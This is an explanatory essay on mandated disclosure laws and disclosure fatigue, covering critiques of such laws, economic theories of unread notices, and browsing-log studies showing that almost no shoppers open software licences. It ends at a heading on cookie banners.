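# Disclosure fatigue and whether mandated disclosure fails

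## What mandated disclosure is and what it means to say it fails

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information to another party or to the public, without a duty to change the product or practice that the information describes. For example, a lender must state the yearly cost of a loan but may still charge it, and a restaurant chain must print the calories in a burger but may still sell it. The discloser is the company, professional or public body that owes the duty. These laws cover credit, medicine, food, privacy, insurance, pollution and the sale of shares, and legislators have recently extended them to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Critics argue that the people who receive the information ignore nearly all of it. Defenders answer that ordinary readers were never the only audience, and that companies behave differently once they have to publish.

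Lawmakers have other tools for the same problems. A ban removes the product or practice. A quality standard excludes anything below a set threshold, and a tax leaves products on sale at a higher price. American tobacco policy combines sales taxes, smoking bans in offices and restaurants, and a warning on the packet, which is the only one of the three that relies on information alone.

Mandated disclosures vary widely. American hospitals must give patients a privacy notice about the use of their records. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the notice ran to six large pages of small print, according to *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010). Before a prostate operation, a surgeon must describe the procedure and alternatives such as radiation and watchful waiting, and the patient then signs a consent form. New York City requires calorie labels in restaurant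 chains with fifteen or more outlets. Anyone who installs iTunes clicks "Accept" under contract terms that Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, put at 32 pages of eight-point type in The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad* (2015). Companies that sell shares to the public must file accountant-certified reports on their earnings and debts, which anyone may read.

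Fine print is a borderline case of mandated disclosure. Apple's lawyers wrote much of the iTunes text to protect the company, as the legal scholar Eric Orts objected in The Regulatory Review. The law mainly requires that buyers have a chance to read it. Corporate filings differ from the other examples because their readers are largely professionals, whereas patients, diners and software users each face a choice of their own.

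### The case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan have made the best-known attack on mandated disclosure. They circulated their article in 2010, published it in a law review in 2011 and expanded it into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014). Its first sentence says that mandated disclosure may be the regulatory tool American lawmakers use most often and with the least success.

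Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and then surveyed other people's studies of whether such mandates work. Their argument rests mostly on credit terms, informed consent and contract fine print. The evidence is fullest in medicine. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision making. In others, patients who had just received far more explanation than a clinic could normally offer still answered only a third to a half of simple questions about it correctly. Outside medicine, 78% to 96% of American suspects waive the rights that police must read to them. This is weaker evidence than the medical findings, because a suspect can understand a right and still waive it. The survey is lawyers' work in support of a thesis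 rather than a systematic review, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider do report contrary results, and they call nutrition labelling relatively successful.

Their larger claim is that failure is built into the technique, because lawmakers, disclosers and readers must all perform well and seldom do.

Lawmakers act on what the article calls trouble stories, such as a family losing its house or a patient dying. Disclosure is an attractive response because it costs the treasury almost nothing and offends few people. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. Lawmakers add to the list of required disclosures with each new story, and hardly anyone campaigns to remove an item.

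Disclosers have to work out what the duty requires. A doctor must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would find significant, but that standard is little help with aspirin, which has more than two dozen listed side effects, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. Reluctant disclosers can comply in form only. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make treatment worse.

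The Clery Act, passed in response to the murder of a student, requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics, and it went wrong at every stage. Its rules count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. One expert who audits colleges said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give totals rather than rates, so a large safe campus can look worse than a small dangerous one, and a college that encourages victims to come forward makes its figures worse. When colleges still handed out printed copies, the same expert found dormitory trash cans full of them.

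Many readers lack the literacy or numeracy that the documents demand. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider put more weight on people's frequent unwillingness to make the decision, which better drafting cannot fix. One study scored patients' desire for information at 80 out of 100 and their desire to make their own medical decisions at 33.

The length of disclosures and their number are separate problems. Overload occurs when a single notice holds more than its reader can absorb, and accumulation occurs when all the notices in a person's life together exceed the attention available. Shortening a form helps only with overload. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage form, and the new version scored well in laboratory tests. But at a real closing the borrower receives at least fifty forms, easily more than a hundred pages, and no single agency has the authority to reduce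 the total. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, compares attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes without counting the other animals.

Disclosure fatigue is the decline in attention to notices as they grow in number, length and frequency. It covers both overload and accumulation, but the evidence for overload is much stronger. For accumulation, the article relies mostly on an imagined consumer, Chris, who reads everything the law puts before him, from the sticker on the toaster cord to an airline's terms, and falls asleep over his refinancing papers. The story makes it clear that nobody could read it all, but it doesn't show how much attention an additional notice takes from the others. The case for repealing harmless but useless notices depends on that amount.

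The authors also hold disclosure responsible for several harms:

- It crowds out better information. Only about half of patients follow their treatment properly, and a clinic that spends its time on privacy forms has less left for teaching them how.
- It favours large firms, because the cost of gathering figures and drafting forms is much the same at any size. Some states require vocational schools to report on as many as twenty topics.
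- It can weaken other protections. A court may strike down an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, and a properly delivered form undercuts that argument.
- It helps educated people most, sometimes at everyone's expense. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they gave notice within 30 days; the few who knew to do so gained a right to sue whose cost went into the price all customers paid.
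- It lets legislators regard a problem as dealt with.

Most of these claims are inferred from incentives. The claim that disclosure benefits some people more than others has more direct support, from studies in which knowledge of credit terms rose with income and education.

### What the critics exempt

The thesis that mandated disclosure fails is narrower than its slogans suggest. It covers only mandates that require one party to a transaction to inform the other so that the other can decide well. The 2010 article excludes securities filings insofar as they are meant for experts, and includes only the provisions meant for amateurs. *Response to Disclosurites*, in The Regulatory Review, also excludes reports that the government collects in order to regulate, such as income reported to the tax authority, emissions reported to the Environmental Protection Agency or bank reserves reported to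 the Federal Reserve. The critique does not extend to private ratings and reviews or to rules against fraud.

They do not always keep to that boundary. In the same reply, they list investor protection among the areas where disclosure "chronically fails". Environmental reporting is also hard to classify. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, American factories disclose their toxic chemicals to both the regulator and the public, and the exemption for reports to government covers only the disclosure to the regulator.

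The article tentatively suggests what should replace mandated disclosure. It favors giving people advice instead of data, in the form of customer ratings and expert recommendations. It also suggests sensible defaults, a standard basic product that every seller must offer, and bans on practices too likely to end in disaster. It accepts that a very simple signal, such as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, can work. Five years later, its two authors wrote more bluntly that "nothing necessarily needs to replace something that doesn't work". They wanted lawmakers to repeal every useless mandate and then ask, problem by problem, whether any regulation was necessary.

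The two sides of the dispute met most directly in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (June 2015), an exchange of seven essays. Ben-Shahar and Schneider opened it by stating that disclosure does not work and cannot be fixed. In the closing essay, they said they did not argue that all disclosure must always fail, only that a few modest successes could not outweigh the many failures. The second position is much easier to defend, and several of their critics would accept a good part of it, but it does not justify abandoning mandated disclosure altogether.

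### Three ways for disclosure to work

Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure by whether it equips people to understand a choice well enough to make a considered decision, according to *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their book. This is the reader route, in which the person addressed reads the information and chooses differently. The route has six steps, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a failure at nearly every one.

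For a disclosure to help, the person must first receive the information. European law requires drug leaflets to give patients the facts about side effects, yet 40% of the leaflets in one study omitted how likely any side effect was. The person must also notice the information, but fewer than 1% of surveyed patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. They must then read it, and even Richard Posner, a federal judge, said he signed his home-loan papers without reading them. They must understand what they read and use it to decide, but patients rarely change their minds after a consent discussion. Finally, the changed choice must do some good. Shoppers who cut down on red meat after reading food labels tended to make up the fat with dairy products.

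Losses compound along such a chain. If 80% of people got through each step, about 26% would reach the end. The 80% figure is optimistic and only for illustration.

The company route needs none of those steps. The company changes its product or conduct because it must disclose. It may be embarrassed, fear losing customers, or never have measured the thing before. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, draws a related distinction between disclosures that help buyers choose among existing products and those that push sellers to improve them, and calls the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad".

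An intermediary is an expert or organisation that reads disclosures and acts on them or explains them to others, such as an analyst, a journalist or a watchdog group. (A related argument holds that a small informed minority of buyers can discipline sellers for everyone.) Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and can get their information without it. That is plausible for a magazine that buys and tests toasters, but much less so for facts that only the company holds. Howland points out in The Regulatory Review that before the environmental mandates, companies were generally unwilling to reveal their chemical data, and many had not gathered it even for themselves.

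### Four meanings of failure

When a critic says that a disclosure law fails, the claim can be any of four, and each calls for different evidence.

| The claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads the disclosure | Click records, time spent on the page |
| Nobody understands it | Comprehension tests, surveys of beliefs |
| Choices do not change | Purchase records, field trials |
| The harm does not fall | Deaths, pollution, debt, prices paid |

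A disclosure law can fail on some of these counts but not others. Every public water supplier in the United States must send its customers a yearly report on water quality. If no household opened the report, none would understand it, and none would switch supplier, since the only alternative for most is expensive bottled water. The law would then have failed on the first three counts. But it would still reduce harm if the supplier cleaned up its water to avoid publishing a bad figure. Ginger Jin, who studies disclosure rules, argued in The Regulatory Review that effects of this kind have occurred.

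Choices can also change without any gain in understanding. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration selected graphic pictures of disease for cigarette packets, under a rule that a federal appeals court later struck down. About half of smokers die of a smoking-related illness, and Bubb reexamined a survey of smokers' beliefs and found that only 41.5% underestimated this risk. A picture that raises everyone's estimate would therefore make most smokers' beliefs less accurate. Yet a study of similar pictures in Canada estimated that they cut smoking prevalence by between 12.1% and 19.6%. A health ministry would probably consider that a success, even if the pictures failed to give people a more accurate understanding of the risk.

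So the choice of test depends partly on what the law is for. Informed consent exists to let patients make decisions about their own treatment, so a consent process that no patient understood would fail even if it made them healthier. A pollution register doesn't have that purpose and can succeed even if nobody reads it. For similar reasons, *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in the Washington Law Review, questions whether "failure" is the right word for what they documented.

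The fourth test is usually the one that matters for policy, and it is also the hardest to apply. *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?* (Fraas and Lutter, 2016) reviewed major US rules issued between 2008 and 2013 and found that regulators rarely applied even the second test, whether a mandate improved understanding. A fall in harm may also have another cause. Smoking declined in the United States while packets carried warnings, but taxes rose and workplaces banned cigarettes over the same years, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute most of the decline to the taxes and bans. To attribute any of it to the warnings, a researcher needs a comparison group that faced the same taxes and bans without the warnings.

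## Theory: when unread information can still work

A good comparison group can show that a disclosure law reduced some harm, but not how. If hardly anyone read the notices, a few careful buyers may have led the company to improve for everyone, or the company may have changed for its own reasons. Economists, lawyers and psychologists have proposed several such mechanisms. They differ in how many people have to read the notices, and some work even if nobody does.

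### The price of reading

Reading a notice takes time, and a sensible person will skip it if that time is worth more than the likely benefit of reading. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how much time people would spend if they read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" multiplied the minutes needed to read one policy by the number of different websites an American visited in a year. The reading time was based on the policies of 75 popular sites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes ten minutes to read.

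The number of sites was harder to establish. The ratings company Nielsen reported that in March 2008 the average user visited 66 different sites at work and 119 at home. McDonald and Cranor subtracted an overlap of 14, which left 171 a month. Multiplying by twelve gives 2,052 a year, but this counts a site again each month that people return to it. Nielsen's weekly figure for home use was 40 sites, so four weeks without repeats would have given 160, and the actual monthly figure of 119 was 74% of that. The equivalent for work was 66%. McDonald and Cranor applied these percentages to the yearly totals and got 1,462 sites. At ten minutes each, that is 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Lower and higher inputs gave 181 to 304 hours a year.

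Few people would read every word, so an online test also measured how long skimming takes. Participants had to find a company's street address, which was always in the last few lines of the policy. They typically took 6.3 minutes, which lowers the yearly total to 154 hours.

The count of websites is the weakest input. Nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year, and the adjustment for repeat visits is based on weeks within a single month. Nielsen reported an overall average of 105 different sites per person in March 2008, far below the 171 used in the calculation. Using 105 gives roughly 150 hours of full reading. Several sites may also share one policy, and a person who worries only about credit card theft can ignore sites that never ask for a card number. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the time needed to compare the policies of rival sites, which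 might double it. The article also gives two figures for its main result, 244 hours in its table and 201 in its conclusion.

People still could not realistically read everything. Even 100 hours a year is two and a half working weeks spent on one type of notice. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, told Tkacik that she did not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

The better-known figure of $781 billion a year for the whole United States is less reliable. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour of leisure at a quarter of it, so sites first visited at work make up about a third of the policies but nearly four-fifths of the cost.

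The choice facing one reader is easier to judge. At McDonald and Cranor's leisure rate of $4.48 an hour, ten minutes spent reading a policy cost about 75 cents. If one policy in a hundred contained something bad enough to make the reader leave, reading would be worthwhile only if leaving saved more than $75 on average. In a small pilot study at their laboratory, some users thought that their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 through a stolen card. Given that belief, they were right not to read. McDonald and Cranor suspected that the belief was wrong, which is a problem for the theory because people who have never read a policy cannot easily judge what reading one would be worth.

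People also neglect information for reasons other than the effort of reading it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of the psychology, point out that people have limited control over what they notice and often avoid unwelcome news. Investors, for instance, check the value of their portfolios less often after the market falls. A shorter notice should attract people who found the old one too long, but it will do little for those who would rather not know.

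### The informed minority

A buyer who doesn't read the terms may still get good ones if enough other buyers do. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) gave the classic legal statement of this argument in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*. They reasoned that in mass markets, a seller usually can't afford to identify the customers who shop carefully or to write a separate contract for them. It must offer everyone the same deal, so competition for careful customers also protects the rest. They concluded that courts and lawmakers should ask whether enough buyers compare offers to keep a market competitive, rather than whether the typical buyer is well informed.

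A simplified version shows how many readers are enough. Suppose that a seller earns a margin of *m* on each sale, that a fair contract term would cost it *c* per sale, and that a share *s* of buyers read the contract and go elsewhere if the term is missing. With *N* buyers, the seller earns *N*(*m* − *c*) if it includes the term. If it omits the term, it keeps only the buyers who don't read, and earns *N*(1 − *s*)*m*. Including the term is at least as profitable when

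*m* − *c* ≥ (1 − *s*)*m*, which simplifies to *s* ≥ *c*/*m*.

If a seller has 1,000 buyers, a margin of $20 on each, and a term that would cost it $1 per buyer, it earns $19,000 by offering the term. If it doesn't offer the term and 50 readers walk away, it earns $20 from each of the other 950, which is also $19,000. The threshold is therefore 5%, and the seller does better to offer the term only if more than 50 readers would leave without it.

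The required share of readers depends heavily on the term's cost and the seller's margin. If the term costs five cents, one reader in 400 customers is enough, but a seller with a margin of $2 would offer the $1 term only if at least half its customers read it. The required share also rises if some readers see the bad term and buy anyway. If only half the readers leave, the seller in the example needs 10% of its buyers to read.

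Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, applied a similar condition to software. Their example of a valuable term was a year of maintenance and support, which they estimated from the prices of 520 products to cost about 20% of the purchase price. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so the margin is close to the full price and the threshold is about 20% of shoppers. They found that far fewer shoppers opened a licence.

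Schwartz and Wilde's own calculation was about price. In their example, a shop sells a clothes dryer for $400, its variable costs are $200, and buyers would pay at most $500. Raising the price to $500 would increase what the shop makes over variable cost from $200 to $300 per sale, so it could lose up to a third of its customers without earning less. If more than a third of buyers visit two or more shops, the increase doesn't pay. Surveys at the time found that about 35% of people buying major appliances did so. Schwartz and Wilde concluded that a market could be competitive even if two-thirds of its customers knew only the price they paid, and they urged caution about expensive disclosure rules.

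They acknowledged that the argument is weaker for contract terms than for prices. Comparing contracts takes more time than comparing prices and requires some legal skill, so people who shop around for a low price may never look at the terms. Sellers can then compete fully on price while all using the same harsh clause.

The result also fails if sellers can tell readers from non-readers. Schwartz and Wilde thought this unlikely in a busy shop but possible where a salesperson spends time with each customer, as in the sale of a new car. In one test they cite, dealers quoted a poorly dressed Black man about $82 more on average than a well-dressed one. An online seller is more like the car dealer, because it can record who opens the terms. A seller can also let careful customers identify themselves. Comcast's arbitration opt-out had this effect. Customers who objected to the clause could opt out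 instead of leaving the company, and the clause still bound everyone else.

Readers must also want roughly the same terms as non-readers. If readers prefer a low price and few protections, competition for their business will leave non-readers with too little protection.

People also have an incentive not to read. If enough others read to keep the terms fair, any one person can safely stop, and if everyone reasons this way, the minority who read disappears. Bakos and colleagues cite earlier legal scholars who expected the internet to make reading easier but thought this free-riding would still leave too few readers. Some people will go on reading out of habit or professional interest, but nothing in the theory ensures there will be enough of them.

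Terms can be fair even in a market without an informed minority. Sellers may fear lawsuits or a bad reputation, and repeat customers may learn about a term when it is applied to them. Bakos and colleagues say they cannot test these possibilities with their records.

### Silence as a signal

Another argument is that good sellers will volunteer information, so buyers can identify the bad ones by their silence. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, which diners cannot see. Diners expect the average, 60, so the two best restaurants gain by publishing their scores. The average of the three silent ones is now 40, and once diners realise this, the restaurant with 60 publishes too. The remaining average is 30, so the restaurant with 40 publishes. Only the worst is left, and diners can infer its score from its silence. If markets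 worked like this, a legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary.

Loewenstein and colleagues trace the argument to papers published by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and consider its assumptions unrealistic. For the argument to hold, a restaurant must know its score and be able to prove it cheaply. Diners must know that scores exist, notice when one is missing and assume the worst. The last two conditions are the hardest to meet, because people tend to pay less attention to missing information than to information in front of them.

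Film studios seem to profit when audiences don't infer that a film withheld from critics is probably bad. A studio that expects bad reviews may release a film without showing it to critics first. If audiences made the inference, these films would open as badly as those that critics had seen and disliked. In the research that Loewenstein and colleagues review, they did better at first. Part of the gap might have another cause, since studios may skip critic screenings for the kinds of film whose fans ignore critics anyway.

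Salad dressing is a closer test of what a mandate adds. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of the fattier dressings chose not to label them. Sales of those dressings fell once labels became compulsory, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles and learned something new from the labels.

Sellers can also all benefit from not disclosing a risk. A company with a slightly safer cigarette could advertise the difference, but only by reminding its customers that cigarettes are dangerous. A company that has never measured a risk has nothing to disclose, so buyers can infer little from the company's silence about how large the risk is.

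### Why a company might change

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known account of how disclosure changes companies' behaviour. It analyses eighteen American and international disclosure policies and describes how a successful one works as an "action cycle". The cycle starts when people notice and understand the new information and act differently because of it. The discloser then notices the change and improves its product or conduct to win them back. In the standard example, diners avoid a restaurant with a poor hygiene grade, and the owner cleans the kitchen.

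The cycle depends on both users and disclosers making the information part of their everyday decisions. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight major policies and concluded that disclosure is effective only when this happens. A grade in a restaurant window meets this condition more easily than a report the diner would have to look up at home, because the diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat.

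In this account, disclosure changes companies through the reactions of customers who read it. Anything that stops readers from using the information therefore also stops the cycle. Even when customers do react, the company must notice that it has lost them and know why they left. This fits Fung and colleagues' finding that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The cycle can still work without a visible customer reaction, because a company that correctly expects to lose customers may improve before it publishes anything, leaving them nothing to react to. To test the cycle, researchers have to check whether companies that did not improve lost business.

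Loewenstein and colleagues propose the "telltale heart effect" to explain why companies sometimes respond to disclosure even when customers are indifferent. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. A company that must publish an embarrassing figure may overestimate how many people will look at it, much as people overestimate how closely others are watching them. Its managers may also feel guilty.

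The evidence for the effect is indirect. Loewenstein and colleagues infer it from cases, such as energy labels on appliances, where they found stronger signs of change among manufacturers than among buyers, but they did not observe what managers believed. The same pattern could arise if a company feared a regulator or a newspaper, or if it responded to a loss of sales too small for researchers to detect. Loewenstein and colleagues also doubt that the effect will last, since sellers should eventually learn that few customers read the information. If they are right, the response to a new disclosure law should be strongest in its early years, and an evaluation done then will overstate the law's lasting effect.

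Disclosure can also make a discloser behave worse. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to give biased advice because the client has been warned. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In one survey experiment, participants imagined advising someone on the number of jelly beans in a jar and earning $50 if that person guessed too high. They thought it less unethical to exaggerate if the other person knew about the $50. In related laboratory experiments with real money, disclosing the conflict left advisers better off and the people they advised worse off. These experiments used stylised tasks and tested disclosure of conflicts of interest, not of facts about a product.

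A simpler mechanism requires no belief about readers. A company has to measure something before it can disclose a figure for it. Someone has to collect the data, someone else has to check them, and a manager has to sign the result, so the manager sees a figure for a problem that nobody had counted before. The US rule on hazardous chemicals at work, for instance, requires companies to evaluate the hazards of every chemical they produce or import, though it bans none. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a labour lawyer's judgement that the rule appears to affect employers' decisions more than those of employees.

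Questions about conduct can work similarly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American public company must either have a code of ethics for its senior financial officers or explain why it has none. A company may find it easier to adopt a code than to write the explanation.

*The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes interviews with mutual fund professionals that support this account. Drafting and updating fund documents brought lawyers into decisions about how to design, market and manage the funds, whether or not investors read the documents. The interviewees do this work as part of their jobs, so they have some reason to think it worthwhile, and interviews cannot show how the funds would have behaved without it.

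Publication can also bind a company to what it has written. In the years before McDonald and Cranor's study, most American websites had no general duty to post a privacy policy. But if a company posted one and broke it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the breach as a deceptive practice. The policy could be used against the company even if no customer had read it, as long as an official had.

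Measurement does not guarantee improvement, because a company can count its accidents without fixing its machinery. If measuring is what helps, a law could require companies to measure and keep the results, or to send them only to a regulator, which weakens the case for publication. Publication adds something only if outsiders act on the figures or if managers behave differently when they expect outsiders to see them.

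The theories make different predictions about what researchers should find.

| Theory | Who must read | What one should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | Nobody | More people read when notices are shorter or the stakes are higher |
| Informed minority | A share of buyers of at least *c*/*m* | Cheap fair terms are common and costly ones rare; terms worsen where sellers can single out readers |
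| Unravelling | Buyers who notice silence and distrust it | Good sellers publish without a law, and a mandate changes little |
| Action cycle | Enough people to affect the discloser | Companies that do not improve lose customers or support |
| Telltale heart effect | Nobody, if companies expect readers | Companies change although customers do not, and the effect fades as companies learn |
| Moral licensing | Nobody, if advisers think that clients have had a warning | Advice becomes more biased after advisers disclose a conflict |
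| Forced measurement | Only people inside the company | Change begins before publication and is greatest where the company had never measured the problem |

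## Records of what people click and open

The informed minority theory depends on how many buyers read the terms, and surveys measure this poorly. In one survey of 147 students, 60% claimed to skim or read parts of a contract before agreeing to it. Browsing records, which log each page a person opens and how long it stays open, give a far lower figure.

### How many shoppers open a software licence

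Bakos and colleagues published the main study of this kind in 2014. They followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for paid software opened the licence agreement. A 2009 version of the study, with 45,091 households and 66 companies, found the same rate and gives the underlying counts.

The records came from a research company's representative panel of 92,411 American households, which had agreed to install a program that logged the address of every web page they opened. Bakos and colleagues took the logs for January 2007 and searched each software company's site for the addresses of its licences. They found 240 licence pages at the 56 companies that sold software and 34 at the ten that gave it away. They left out companies that made buyers agree to the licence at checkout, because they wanted to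 see who would read one voluntarily.

Many visitors to a software site are not shopping. Some want a manual for a program they already own, and some came to Apple's site to watch its commercials. So the study used three definitions of a shopper, ranging from anyone who viewed two pages to someone who began to pay. It also combined each person's visits to a company's site over the month, since people often visit several times before buying. It counted a licence as opened if the page stayed on the screen for at least one second, so accidental clicks counted too.

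| Who counts as a shopper for paid software | Visits, combined by month | Visits with a licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
| Anyone who viewed at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Anyone who began to pay | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

The few who opened a licence rarely stayed long enough to read it. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the median viewer left after about 30 seconds, enough time to read 125 to 150 words. The six people who opened a licence and also began to pay stayed for a median of 94 seconds, still less than a fifth of the time required.

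Visitors opened the licences of free programs more often, in 0.38% of monthly visits under the loosest definition, perhaps because they suspected a catch. They also opened the licences of companies with lower revenues more often. Both patterns fit the idea that people read when they expect it to be worth their time. Price fits this idea less well, because visitors overall opened licences more often when the software was more expensive, but those who had begun to pay did so less often. All these differences are small compared with how rarely every group opened licences. The highest rate for any group in the study was 0.63%.

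### Terms that so few readers could protect

About 0.1% of shoppers were observed reading, while the informed minority formula requires 20% for a year of support, or 200 times as many.

By the same formula, if 0.17% of buyers read the contract and all of them would leave over a bad term, a seller would keep the good term only if it cost less than 0.17% of the price. For a program at the sample's median price of $63.50, that is about 11 cents. Bakos and colleagues accept that a fairer clause on settling disputes might cost that little, but they doubt that a seller would rewrite its contract to keep one customer in 1,000. Warranties and support, which matter more to buyers, cost far more.

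The result doesn't depend much on how one defines a shopper. If only people who began to pay or opened a licence counted as shoppers, readers would make up 1.37% of them, enough to protect a term costing about 87 cents on the same program.

Yet in an earlier sample of 647 software licences, about three-quarters of the companies promised a period of free support, typically a year, which is expensive to provide. If readers of the fine print were the only pressure on sellers, that promise should have been rare. Sellers may have offered it to protect their reputations, or because they could advertise it on the product page, where shoppers would see it without opening the licence. Almost all the licences in that sample were less generous to buyers than the rules that apply when a contract is silent, but not all of them offered only the legal minimum. So although the browsing records are strong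 evidence against the informed minority as an explanation of software terms, they are weak evidence that the terms are bad.

### Making the licence easier to find

One reply is that people would read licences if sellers didn't hide them. In May 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules for courts, approved principles for software contracts based partly on this idea. Under the principles, online sellers should show the licence beside an "I agree" button that the buyer must click.

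In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) tested whether shoppers are more likely to open a licence when it is more prominent. The article also appeared in Spanish, as *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2017). The study uses the same January 2007 logs but covers 81 sellers, including 25 that required buyers to click "I agree". For each seller, Marotta-Wurgler counted the extra clicks a shopper needed to reach the licence from the normal purchase route. The following counts are for visits of at least five pages.

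| Where the seller put the licence | Visits | Licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside a compulsory "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click away | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks away | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks away | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or more clicks away | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

Visitors were about ten times as likely to open a licence one click away as one three clicks away, but they still opened the closer one in only one visit in 350. A button that visitors had to click led to no more openings than an ordinary link. Marotta-Wurgler concludes that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and assessing a licence, since making it easier to find changed so little.

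Sellers chose where to put their licences, so some of these differences may come from their products or customers. A companion article, Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), adjusts for company size, product price, and shoppers' age and income. After the adjustment, requiring shoppers to click "I agree" was associated with slightly less reading among shoppers in general and slightly more among those who had begun to pay, though the increase was small enough to be chance.

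The unadjusted figures are a little more favourable to the button. Averaged over six ways of counting visits, it raised the share of shoppers who opened the licence by 0.36 percentage points, or one additional reader for every 278 shoppers. The best result came from the 205 people who had begun to pay and had to click "I agree" on the way, three of whom opened the licence. With so few people, the true rate could be from zero to 3%, and even 3% would protect only terms that cost a seller less than 3% of the price.

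Three sellers displayed the full text in a box beside the button. Every buyer had it on the screen, so Marotta-Wurgler could measure only how long the page stayed open. The median was 65 seconds, and in that time buyers also had to type in details such as their name, address or card number.

*Do Users Read License Agreements?*, an analysis by the consultancy MeasuringU, used installation logs from about 2,500 users of consumer programs who had volunteered to share their data. When a program showed its licence during installation, the median user spent six seconds on that screen, enough time to read perhaps 25 words.

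Reading could still matter if harsh terms stopped the few people who read licences from buying. To test this, Marotta-Wurgler scored each licence on 23 common terms, such as warranties, limits on liability and the right to transfer the program. A licence lost a point for each term worse for the buyer than the legal default and gained a point for each better one. Scores could range from −17 to +6. People who opened a licence were equally likely to buy whatever its score.

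This second finding is much less certain than the first. So few people chose to open a licence that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many of them also left within a minute, and someone who has read 150 words of a contract may not have reached the harsh clause. The result suggests that opening a licence seldom changes a purchase, but it is weak evidence of what buyers would do if they understood the terms.

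Sellers do not seem to use late disclosure to slip in worse terms. In an earlier study of 515 software sellers, Marotta-Wurgler found that contracts buyers could see only after paying were no more one-sided than contracts they could see beforehand. If almost nobody reads the contract in either case, a seller gains little by hiding it.

### What buyers know without opening the page

A log of page openings doesn't show whether someone understood a page or just left it open on the screen. Download counts for company filings have the same limitation. Logs can also omit people who know the terms without having opened them.

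Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, asked Facebook users about provisions of the company's contract that they had not read. The users could judge many of them accurately, but a few terms were worse than they expected. Reading the terms they guessed correctly would have added nothing, so an opening rate near zero exaggerates how uninformed users are. Disclosure could help with the few unpleasant surprises, and Ayres and Schwartz would have courts presume such terms unenforceable unless the company had given them special prominence.

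Shoppers might also learn about terms from reviews. Bakos and colleagues checked this using 25 popular websites likely to discuss licences, including Consumer Reports and several technology news sites. About 16% of the monthly visits in their data came from shoppers who had also used at least one of these sites. But shoppers opened a page about licence terms in only three of 148,552 browsing sessions. Two of those shoppers were downloading a program that scans licences for troublesome clauses, and the third was looking at a parody.

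The logs could not record conversations with friends, what a buyer remembered from an earlier version of the same program, or protection that reached buyers without their knowledge. In February 2009, for example, a consumer website noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. The news spread to a major outlet, and Facebook changed the terms again. Intermediaries brought about this change, and only a handful of people had to read the terms. Intermediaries are less likely to help customers of the hundreds of small software sellers whose contracts no newspaper would write about.

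The findings also come from one month in 2007 and one kind of product. Buyers may take more care over a lease or a loan. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that the informed minority argument does not hold up "in this market" and that other markets need their own studies. Software was a favourable place to look for an informed minority, though, because online shoppers can easily compare contracts.

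The logs show that attention to licences was already close to zero in January 2007, but not whether it had declined. To measure disclosure fatigue, a study would have to follow the same people as the number of notices grew.

### Cookie banners and the meaning of a click

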